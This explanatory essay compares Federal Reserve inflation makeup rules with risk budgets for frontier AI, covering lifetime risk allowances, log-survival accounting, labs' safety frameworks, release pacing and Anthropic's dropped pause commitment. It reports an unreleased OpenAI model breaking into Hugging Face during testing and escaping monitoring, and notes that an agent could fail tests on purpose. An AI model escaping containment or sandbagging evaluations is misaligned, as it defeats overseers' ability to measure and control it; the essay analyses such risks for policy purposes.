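But people can trust a central bank to return inflation to 2% without believing that inflation will average 2%. In March 2022, Sumner estimated from bond prices that investors expected inflation of about 3.2% a year for five years and about 2% after that. They expected the Fed to regain its target without offsetting the excess. Prices in January 2030 would then be 9.6% above the path, whereas the 2020 estimate had put them almost 6% below it. On this evidence, the averaging promise failed to keep the long-run price level predictable, which was its purpose.

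According to Brookings' *The Fed does listen*, former Fed economists William English and Brian Sack saw the same weakness in 2024. They doubted that the promise did much to shape public expectations, since it did not specify an averaging period or indicate how large or long an overshoot might be.

### Would a symmetric rule have worked?

Several economists think the Fed's mistake was to make up for inflation below its 2% target but not above it. Beckworth and Horan illustrate this with a five-year period in which inflation is on target apart from a one-year shock. If the central bank ignores past misses, inflation averages 1.2% over the period when the shock is a drop to −2%, and 2.8% when it is a jump to 6%. A symmetric makeup rule returns the average to 2% in both cases, while the Fed's rule does so only after the drop. If the two shocks are equally likely, inflation under the Fed's rule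 averages 2.4%.

Richard Clarida, then vice chair of the Fed, openly called the makeup rule asymmetric in November 2020. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, explained that makeup was meant to counter the downward pull on inflation expectations when interest rates cannot go below zero. The asymmetry made sense if nearly all large misses were shortfalls, because correcting only those would keep average inflation close to 2%. The Fed was relying on that pattern to continue, but in the next large miss inflation rose well above 2%.

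Sumner believed that the Fed had promised a symmetric average and then abandoned it. Beckworth and Horan think it never made such a promise, and the wording of the 2020 statement supports them, since it calls for makeup only after periods of low inflation. Sumner's reading was still natural, because people who hear that inflation will average 2% can reasonably expect high years to count as well as low ones.

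Supporters of symmetry rely on the same effect of expectations that makes price-level targets attractive in theory. Cochrane (2025), in *The Next Strategy Reviews*, suggests that people would have expected less inflation if they had thought the Fed would later push it below 2%. Sumner predicted in 2022 that without that belief the Fed would have to tighten much harder, with a far greater risk of recession. By August 2025, inflation had fallen to 2.6% and unemployment was only 4.2%, so the lack of symmetry did less harm than Sumner had feared.

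The main objection to symmetry is that it makes shortages more harmful. If a war pushes up the price of oil, a central bank with a price-level target has to force other prices down to compensate, which further reduces output and jobs. For this reason Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, proposed in 2017 that the Fed make up for misses only while interest rates were stuck at zero. The Fed drew heavily on that proposal in 2020.

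Beckworth and Horan would avoid the problem by targeting the path of nominal GDP, the total dollars spent on what the economy produces. If a shortage raises prices by 3% and cuts output by 3%, total spending barely changes and the central bank does nothing. If a boom lifts spending 3% above its path, the bank brings it back down. *Post-pandemic Inflation and Improving FAIT with Nominal GDP Level Targeting* (Binder, 2024) recommends the same change. Under either proposal, the Fed might not have had to reverse the whole 9% rise above the price path, because it could have left price rises caused by shortages in place.

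Binder estimates that spending was above its pre-pandemic trend from the second quarter of 2021. Beckworth and Horan calculate that their rule would have required higher interest rates by the middle of that year, well before the Fed acted. But they calculated this afterwards, and nobody has yet used such a rule during a crisis. The Fed could also have raised rates earlier without a makeup rule. Orphanides argues that simple published rules for setting interest rates, which the Fed's staff already calculated, would have helped the Fed avoid acting too late.

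*Rethinking Fed operations* raises a more basic doubt about targets for the level of prices or spending. Such targets require the public to trust a promise lasting decades, which the Fed has never shown that it can keep. Binder also accepts that changing the target while inflation is still above 2% could look like an attempt to avoid bringing it back down to 2%. The 2021 experience strengthens the case against one-sided makeup, but it is unclear whether the public would have believed a symmetric promise.

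### Saved budget and spent budget

The failure of the Fed's makeup rule is poor evidence against carrying overshoots forward, because the Fed never promised or tried to make up for an overshoot. Its rule permitted higher inflation after a period below 2%. This is like letting a robot fleet bank the unused part of its allowance after a quarter with fewer incidents than the city allows.

The Fed's makeup rule is better evidence about saving unused risk budget on vague terms. Suppose a city limits a robot fleet to 10 incidents a quarter, and the fleet has only 6 in each quarter for a year, leaving 16 unused. The city then says the fleet may go moderately above 10 for some time, and the fleet has 22 incidents the next quarter. The operator can say it is using its savings, while the city wonders whether a software update has made the robots more dangerous. The city has a reason to wait because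 it promised to tolerate some excess, much as the Fed did in 2021.

An exact balance would tell the city that 4 of the 16 saved incidents were left, just as Sumner's price path indicated in April 2021 that the shortfall since January 2020 was gone. The city could also cap the savings or let them expire, so that good results from an older version of the software don't offset incidents caused by a new one. It would still have to investigate the 22 incidents, because a faulty robot is unsafe even when the saved budget covers its incidents.

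If the city also forgives overshoots that exceed the savings, its rule has the same asymmetry as the Fed's. The operator earns credit in good quarters but doesn't have to make up the excess from bad ones, so incidents can average more than 10 a quarter over the years. Banking keeps the total within the limit only if the operator can't use more than it has saved or has to offset any excess later.

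Unlike the Fed, the city doesn't need to bring a low average back up. It might still allow banking to accommodate seasonal demand for deliveries or to reward careful operators.

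## A lifetime allowance of catastrophic risk

The strictest kind of risk budget never refills. A user called SquirrelInHell proposed one for extinction risk in *Risk Contracts*, a post published on 30 September 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. SquirrelInHell wrote the post in 35 minutes and called it a crackpot idea, but in the comments SquirrelInHell and a critic argued directly over whether surviving a risk should restore the budget.

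### How the contracts work

Each person starts with a small allowance, expressed as a probability of destroying the world. Before acting, they estimate the chance that the action will destroy the world and subtract it from their allowance, which must never fall below zero. People can trade allowances, as companies trade carbon emission permits. Someone who wants to run a dangerous experiment can buy allowance from others, which leaves the total unchanged.

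A lifetime allowance is carry-over with no end date. A holder who uses a lot this year has less left for all later years, and can get more only if someone else agrees to be more careful.

SquirrelInHell's sample contract gives its holder a risk allowance of five in a trillion. In the comments, the figure is one in a thousand trillion for each person alive in 2016. For a world of about 7.5 billion people, the first figure adds up to almost 4% and the second to about 7.5 in a million. A single AI company running at the 1% monthly limit that the AI Futures Project proposes would use up the larger total in under four months. In its first month alone, it would use about 1,300 times the smaller total. The critic asked where such numbers come from, since whoever sets the first budget presumably has to weigh pros and cons. SquirrelInHell answered that people would choose the first budget arbitrarily.

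The critic also doubted that anyone could measure the risk. Carbon emissions are easy to measure, but it is hard to know whether threatening a rival makes the end of the world more or less likely. SquirrelInHell replied that an upper bound on the risk is enough. If engineers know how far each extra error-checking module reduces the risk, they can work out how many modules the budget requires, much as rocket designers decide how many backup components to install.

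Another commenter brought up Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its models had shown little risk. Model error is a serious problem for numbers this small. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the engineers have overlooked a fatal flaw, a calculated bound of five in a trillion means very little. The commenter added that limits based on a model encourage people to take risks the model leaves out.

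### Passing the allowance to new AIs

Anyone who builds an AI has to give it part of their own allowance. The builder must also deduct the chance that the AI will break its contract, because the rules treat any breach as equivalent to destroying the world. If that chance is one in a trillion, the builder deducts one trillionth, on top of the allowance given to the AI. The same rules apply when that AI builds another.

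Suppose each AI reserves a quarter of its risk allowance for its own actions and a quarter for the chance that its successor breaks the contract, then passes the remaining half to that successor. If the first AI has five trillionths, its successors get 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and so on. The total risk counted against the allowance stays within the original five trillionths, however long the chain is. If each AI instead received a new allowance of five trillionths, a chain of a thousand AIs could use five thousand trillionths.

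This guarantee requires a growing amount of safety work. SquirrelInHell assumes that each unit of work halves a successor's chance of failure. In the example, the first successor's chance of failure can be at most 1.25 in a trillion, which takes 40 units of work to reach from certain failure. The next successor needs 41 units and the one after that 42, so ten successors need 445 units in total and a hundred need 8,950. Because each successor needs one unit more than the last, the total eventually grows with the square of the number of successors.

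This calculation assumes that each AI builds only one successor. An AI that makes many copies has to divide the allowance among them. If the copies share a flaw, they may all fail together, and the contract then allows the group's risk to be counted as a single amount instead of adding up each copy's risk.

SquirrelInHell points out that a builder can influence whether an AI keeps its contract, which is harder to do with another person. But no current method can show that an AI will keep its commitments nearly this reliably.

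### Does surviving refill the budget?

The critic thought a budget would be a mistake even if people could measure risk perfectly. Suppose you drive to the cinema on Friday, which adds a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. The trip is a real risk on Thursday, but by Saturday you are home unharmed with your whole life still ahead of you. The critic treated risks that have passed as bygones, and concluded that the budget replenishes itself and that you should simply compare the benefits and risks of each trip.

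SquirrelInHell replied that the budget doesn't refill after a safe trip, because the trip uses up the same amount however it turns out. That amount is the share of possible futures that the action destroys, weighted by their probability. If ten million people take the same trip, one of them is likely to die, and the safe return of the others doesn't undo that death.

Both descriptions are correct. The critic describes the risk that remains for someone who has survived, and SquirrelInHell describes the total risk as seen from the start.

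### Seven pulls of the trigger

The critic illustrated the point with Russian roulette. A revolver has six chambers and one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before each pull, so every pull has a one in six chance of being fatal. If the player starts with a risk budget of 1 and each pull uses 1/6, the budget runs out after six pulls. A seventh pull brings the total to 7/6, which cannot be a probability. The true chance of surviving seven pulls is (5/6)⁷, or 28%, so the chance of death is 72%.

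Simple addition also makes the amount deducted from the allowance depend on how the player describes the game. Seven pulls use up 7/6 if they are counted separately, but only 0.72 if they are counted as a single game.

Adding up the risk of each pull overstates the chance of death because it assumes the player is certain to be alive for every pull. The player has only a 33% chance of surviving the first six pulls, so the seventh adds 5.6 percentage points to the chance of death as measured from the start, compared with 16.7 for the first.

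SquirrelInHell knew about this error and considered it negligible for small probabilities. It is negligible for an allowance of five in a trillion, but not for the risks that people now discuss for AI. At 1% a month, adding the monthly risks gives a 100% chance of catastrophe after 100 months, but the true figure is 63%.

The solution is to charge for each action using the natural logarithm of the chance of surviving it. If an action has probability p of being fatal, then

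charge = −ln(1 − p)

Chances of survival multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so these charges add up exactly. The charge for one pull is −ln(5/6), or 0.182. The charge for seven pulls is 1.276, whether the player counts them separately or as one game, and e⁻¹·²⁷⁶ is the 28% chance of surviving all seven.

| Pulls | Charge by adding probabilities | Charge by log-survival | True chance of death |
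|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 42.1% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.094 | 66.5% |
| 7 | 1.167 | 1.276 | 72.1% |
| 12 | 2.000 | 2.188 | 88.8% |

A budget set this way equals −ln(1 − R), where R is the highest acceptable total risk. Someone willing to accept a 50% chance of death gets a budget of 0.693, which is enough for three pulls but not four. Certain death has an infinite charge, so no finite budget can cover it, whereas under simple addition a budget of 1 would cover one certain catastrophe.

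The charges add up exactly only if each one uses the chance that the pull is fatal, given that the player has survived so far. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gun is empty. The first pull then has an 8.3% chance of being fatal. Surviving it makes an empty gun slightly more likely, so the chance for the second pull falls to 7.6%. The second charge is therefore smaller, but the first still counts in full.

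Measuring risk by log-survival resolves the complaint about 7/6, but it doesn't settle whether the budget should reset. A regulator could use log-survival and still reset the count every month.

### What a survivor can ignore

Someone who has survived six pulls faces the same one in six chance of death on the seventh as on the first. If the prize was worth the risk before, it still is, provided neither the prize nor the player's life has changed in value. For one person who bears the whole risk and weighs it correctly, the critic is right, and a budget can only make the decision worse. *Mildly against COVID risk budgets* makes a similar objection to the limits some people set on their exposure during the pandemic. Such a budget saves time on working out and discussing risks, but it can make someone skip a party that was worth the risk.

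The critic's argument applies to a survivor deciding what to do next, but not to someone deciding in advance whether the allowance should refill. A rule that permits one pull ever and a rule that permits one pull a day leave survivors of the first day in the same position. Before the first pull, however, the first rule carries a 17% chance of death and the second a 99.6% chance within 30 days. If the rule's author wanted to keep the total risk below 20%, surviving the first pull is no reason to switch to the second rule.

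A survivor may still want to refill the allowance. Central banks face the same time inconsistency when they are tempted to abandon a price path. The temptation could be harder to resist here, because everyone who votes on whether to refill the world's allowance will have survived the earlier risks, and no victims will be there to object.

Past chances can also matter for fairness, even after their outcome is known. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss tossing a coin to decide which of two people receives a good. They consider why, if a toss is fairer than simply choosing someone, it shouldn't be repeated after the coin has landed. Their answer is that with a second toss, the loser of the first would have had a three-quarters chance overall, and the winner only a quarter.

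The same reasoning could apply to a shared risk allowance. Suppose ten AI companies each receive a tenth of the total, and one uses its whole share on a profitable experiment. If the regulator then refills that company's allowance, it gets a second share, while a careful competitor that has used none of its own gets nothing extra. That is unfair to the competitor even if the experiment harmed nobody.

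Bradley and Stefánsson don't think the past always matters in this way. In another of their examples, a player bets on coloured balls in an urn and learns something about the urn partway through. They see little reason to stick to the original plan there, because the player keeps no benefit from the earlier stage, whereas in the example of the AI companies the profit remains.

SquirrelInHell's best argument concerns people who can't easily coordinate. Someone might accept a one in a thousand chance of destroying the world for an enormous personal gain. If a thousand people each do so once, the chance of destruction is 63%. Each person receives the whole gain from their own gamble but bears only a small part of the harm. If they act one after another, each can also see that the world has survived so far, and each has the same reason to go ahead as the people before them.

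This shows that they need a common rule, but the rule doesn't have to take past risks into account. A government could charge each person for the expected harm to everyone, and the price of a given risk would be the same however many risks came before it. But officials may not know how much people stand to gain. If they underestimate it, many more people will pay the charge than expected, and the total risk will be higher than intended. A fixed allowance limits the total directly if the risk estimates are sound.

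Either system has to collect payments before the disaster. One commenter offered to bet at any odds that humanity would still exist in ten years, a safe offer because nobody would be alive to collect if the commenter lost.

Seen from the start, later extinction risks add less to the chance of catastrophe than earlier ones, as the seventh pull of the trigger did. So the case for a fixed total doesn't rest on later risks doing more harm, as it might with leaked personal records.

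### Risk per century and total risk

Philosophers have a related dispute over whether to describe extinction risk per century or as a total over the whole future. Nick Bostrom argued that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, since Earth could support 10¹⁶ people in the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that this holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk per century, that risk could be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Toby Ord estimates the risk this century at 16.6%.

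Thorstad also argues that people today have little control over the total. They may be able to make this century safer, but probably not a century a million years from now. Thorstad is writing about the value of reducing risk and doesn't mention budgets, but the argument raises a problem for any lifetime allowance, because later generations can refill it.

Thorstad's formulas also give a rough estimate of how much more a permanent reduction in risk is worth than a temporary one. If total extinction risk is 20% per century, reducing biological risk by 1% in every century is worth about five times as much as doing so only in this century. If total risk is 1% per century, the ratio is about a hundred. A lasting limit is therefore most valuable when the world is otherwise fairly safe.

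Some critics, including Bentham's Bulldog (2025) in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, reject Thorstad's conclusion that these corrections could seriously weaken the case for reducing extinction risk. A common reply is that the risk need not stay constant, because humanity might get through a dangerous period and then become much safer. Assuming constant risk makes a large difference. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, uses the 0.1% annual chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years.

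*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes the whole future with a hazard curve, which plots the hazard at each moment. The area under the curve is the cumulative hazard, as in Gan's model, and equals the sum of the log-survival charges. If the hazard stays constant above zero, the area grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. A risk budget that resets to the same level each period has this effect if people use all of it every time.

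A budget can refill and still limit the total if each new allowance is smaller than the last. Suppose a regulator allows a hazard of 0.01 in the first decade and halves the allowance every decade after that. If everyone stays within the limits, the total can never exceed 0.02, or about a 2% chance of catastrophe. Survivors get a new allowance every decade, and the regulator doesn't have to track what they used before. But if the hazard in the first decade is 0.03, the total can reach 0.04 unless the regulator deducts the excess from later allowances.

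Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish between the risks of developing a technology, such as building an AI whose effects are immediate and unknown, and the risks of living with it. In the simplest version of their model, a given set of discoveries carries the same total development risk however quickly people make them. A monthly limit that resets would then spread this risk over more months without reducing it, unless developers used the extra time to make the work safer. Slowing down does reduce the total if running several experiments at once is riskier than running them one at a time.

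The risk from living with a hazardous technology accumulates over time. Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.001 a year, and a replacement would remove that hazard but carry a one-off hazard of 0.02. Waiting 50 years to develop the replacement would add 0.05 to the total risk without avoiding the 0.02. But if the world had only 0.01 of its lifetime allowance left, the rule would forbid the replacement, even though developing it now is safer than waiting. To avoid this, the rule would have to give credit for risks that an action removes, which SquirrelInHell's sample rules don't do.

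## Frontier developers' risk thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards required for models that have them. The limits in these frameworks apply to a model, a release or a training run. No company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable ones, works to a yearly or lifetime allowance of catastrophic risk. In effect, the allowance resets with every new model, so a company that releases models faster gets more allowances a year.

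### What each limit applies to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. OpenAI doesn't say how likely severe harm would have to be to rule out a release.

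Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Each of these runs would have to pass its own check.

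Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached such a level, the company reviews a written argument that the safeguards are adequate.

All three companies have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which also treats each model separately. A signatory defines risk levels, mainly by what a model can do, and may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A serious incident can oblige the company to reassess the model involved, but it doesn't reduce the risk the company may accept from its next model.

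Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, comes closest to considering total risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on all the models it has released, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The report must include an overall assessment, and Anthropic (2026) describes the reports on its policy updates page as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the policy sets no maximum for the total. Instead, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

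Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main claims about misaligned models (those with goals their developers didn't intend) in terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". These terms may accurately reflect how little anyone knows, but a regulator can't add them together or subtract them from a risk budget.

### After a breach

None of these documents lowers a company's risk limit because it exceeded the previous one. Anthropic must instead use its next report to disclose noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards and discuss how they affected the level of risk. It also promises to take proportional corrective action if an employee reports a breach of the policy and the company confirms it.

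One small breach led to a looser rule. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic judged that this lapse and a few others had posed minimal risk. The change may well have improved the tests, but a makeup rule would have done the opposite and brought the next deadline forward.

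The same 2024 revision included something close to a running count. Anthropic had to do a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Small upgrades added up until they triggered an assessment, and then the count returned to zero. A reset makes sense here because the count measured untested changes, and after the assessment those changes had been tested.

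OpenAI tightened its rules in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

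These measures were burdensome, but OpenAI didn't make up for the breach by adding a period of extra caution to match its size. It let each piece of work resume once that work met the new security standard. A developer that resets its risk budget each period would have done the same, since the incident had shown that the safeguards were too weak. OpenAI also chose the measures itself, rather than having them apply automatically as a penalty, and announced that it would revise its framework.

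### Limits that name a unit of time

Aviation and nuclear power set risk limits per unit of use. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, which Ziosi and colleagues contrast with AI frameworks, applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification guidance, regulators derived the limit from a serious accident rate of about one per million flight-hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, so the target for all such failures together was one in 10 million per flight-hour. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and allotted each a hundredth of that total.

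Each limit is therefore a share of a larger risk budget, and no AI framework has such a budget. The total number of catastrophic system failures still depends on how much people fly. If airlines ran exactly at the target, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a year, and a fleet that flew twice as much would average two. But anyone who knows the number of flight-hours can calculate this in advance and decide whether the limit is still strict enough.

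A plant that ran for 40 years at the UK nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year would expose a person to about a 0.4% chance of death. An operator that replaces the control system twice in one year doesn't get two more allowances. Neither industry's limit carries overshoots forward, because each caps a rate without tracking a running balance.

In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, proposed that developers state their risk tolerance in the same way, as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time. A company might accept at most a 0.1% chance per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Since nobody can measure that chance directly, the company would translate it into test scores and the standard of safeguards each score requires. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability,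 the company must have defences against misuse that meet a matching standard, or pause development or release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used that proposal to score twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the gap comes from measures at least one competitor has already adopted. The scores cover written commitments, not practice, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

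Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance. Without one, a company implicitly decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine that decision. A stated tolerance also makes any later weakening visible. The main difficulty is that an AI company's annual risk figure would be largely a guess, whereas aviation regulators had a long record of accidents to count. Judging a risk to be "low" is also guesswork, though, and it doesn't show how the total risk changes when a company doubles its number of releases.

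| Rule | What the limit applies to | Is there a maximum for the total? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each model | No | Company decides |
| Google DeepMind | Each model | No | Company decides |
| Anthropic | Each model or group of similar models | No, but reports assess overall risk | Company discloses and corrects |
| EU Code of Practice | Each model | No | Company may have to reassess the model |
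| Aviation | Each type of failure, per flight-hour | A target of one in 10 million per flight-hour | No deduction from later limits |
| UK nuclear power | Each plant, per year | Each plant's limit covers a full year | No deduction from later limits |

### How faster releases loosen the limit

On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. If a framework allowed each release a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Google has not set, a company with two releases a year could face a risk of about 0.2% a year. Four releases could bring the risk to about 0.4% in seven weeks, and a full year at that pace would mean about 30 releases and a risk of about 3%. The company would comply with the framework at every release, but its annual risk would be 15 times as high without anyone having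 decided to accept the increase.

The risk grows this fast only if each release brings a new danger. When a new model replaces an old one, the chance that either model does something catastrophic in a given month may hardly change. Adding up the allowances also overstates the risk if several models share a flaw. Addition is more accurate when each release has new abilities and people keep using the older models, which they can do once they have downloaded them.

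A limit per release also rewards a company for splitting one large upgrade into several small ones. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already publicly analysed. A series of small upgrades without an analysis would eventually trigger this rule, because each new model is compared only with those Anthropic has analysed.

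A regulator could divide an annual risk budget by the expected number of releases. If the budget were 1% and the company planned four releases, each could have about 0.25%. A fifth release would have to wait until the next year or use whatever the first four left unused. This would give companies a reason to skip minor releases, but it could also delay a release that fixes a safety problem, unless the regulator exempted releases that reduce risk.

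Another option is to limit the pace of AI development directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable successors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

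A 90-day wait would allow about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. If each step carried a risk of 0.1%, the annual risk would be at most about 0.4% or 0.6%, respectively, so the wait would turn a limit per model into a limit per year. Anthropic is going to try a 14-day version, which would allow 26 steps a year.

Anthropic seems to accept that its existing rules leave a gap here. Its October roadmap says that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. The company plans a framework for this by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

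Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that don't depend on the calendar. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes them as a series of "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. More frequent releases wouldn't loosen this rule, because a new release doesn't bring a new allowance. But a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so the other measurements would have to detect that gain.

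### Marginal risk

Several companies judge their models partly by marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of models already available. If a free model already explains how to carry out a cyberattack, withholding a second model that gives the same explanation prevents few attacks and denies other users its benefits.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

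The objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose three companies take turns releasing models, and each release adds the maximum allowed 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophe. After 15 releases, the annual risk is 3 percentage points higher, even though every release complied with the limit. An inflation target also lets the price level drift, but inflation can miss the target in either direction. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

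Judging models by their marginal risk can also leave nobody responsible. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can point to the other's model and argue that its own adds almost nothing. Anthropic's definition refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid the risks from a competitor's model, but a government could restrict both companies. A company that can't influence its competitors can therefore reasonably consider marginal risk, but it is a poor basis for a rule that covers them all.

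It also suits some dangers better than others. A person who wants help making a weapon needs only one capable model, so a second may add little risk. But if two companies each run a model that might sabotage the company's research, the second model adds a risk of its own.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report when a marginal comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

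One of Anthropic's thresholds uses a fixed baseline. To decide whether a model could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether the team would need a world-leading specialist if it instead had access only to, for example, the best AI models of 2023. Later AI releases therefore can't make the model look less dangerous. But the baseline doesn't determine Anthropic's response, and the company can still rely partly on a marginal comparison when it decides whether to release the model.

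### One clean test and many attempts

A risk estimate for a release also has to specify how many attempts it covers. Before release, developers often divide a dangerous task, such as an AI agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, into steps and run the agent a few times on each. After release, the agent may try thousands of times.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much a record of nothing but failures can prove. In one example, an agent fails all ten tests at each of a task's four steps. The developer wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports a limit of 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step, if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

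The difference arises because the tests can't rule out a low success rate. An agent that succeeds at each step 8.8% of the time still has a 2.5% chance of failing 40 tests in a row. If it loses all progress whenever it fails, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance that any given four consecutive attempts all succeed is about 1 in 16,600. If it keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, so it has a 0.8% chance of finishing within 10 attempts, a 9% chance within 20 and a more than 99.9% chance within 169.

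The number of tests needed for a longer campaign also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. In this example, when risks are rare, covering ten times as many attempts takes about 1.8 times as many tests if failure erases all progress, about 3.2 times as many if the agent can save its progress halfway, and ten times as many if it keeps all of it.

A regulator that limits an agent's attempts can safely restart the count each month only if something also erases the agent's progress. Suppose the limit is 10 attempts a month and the agent has an 8.8% success rate. If the agent loses its progress at the end of each month, it has about a 2.4% chance of completing the task in three months. If stolen passwords or saved files let it continue where it stopped, the three months amount to one campaign of 30 attempts, and the chance is 27%.

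These calculations assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed after release than it was in the tests, and the tests can't establish this. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. An agent could fail every test on purpose, and its failures would then not be evidence of how it would behave after release.

### The withdrawn promise to pause

Any rule that requires caution later depends on the company keeping its word, and Anthropic's most important promise of this kind did not last. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy, in September 2023, to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of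 catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced the promise to pause on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it couldn't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued, as it did for considering marginal risk, that total risk depends on every developer and that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

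Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

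That leaves out the case when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause then too, but doesn't promise one. The gap resembles the escape clauses that economists studied for price-level targets, which did the most damage when central banks used them after large misses. A promise to pause matters most when the risk is high and competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic has released itself from the promise in that situation. Anthropic also decides whether the conditions hold.

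In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The coalition accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February decision. By Anthropic's own account, the earlier commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, yet Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping it.

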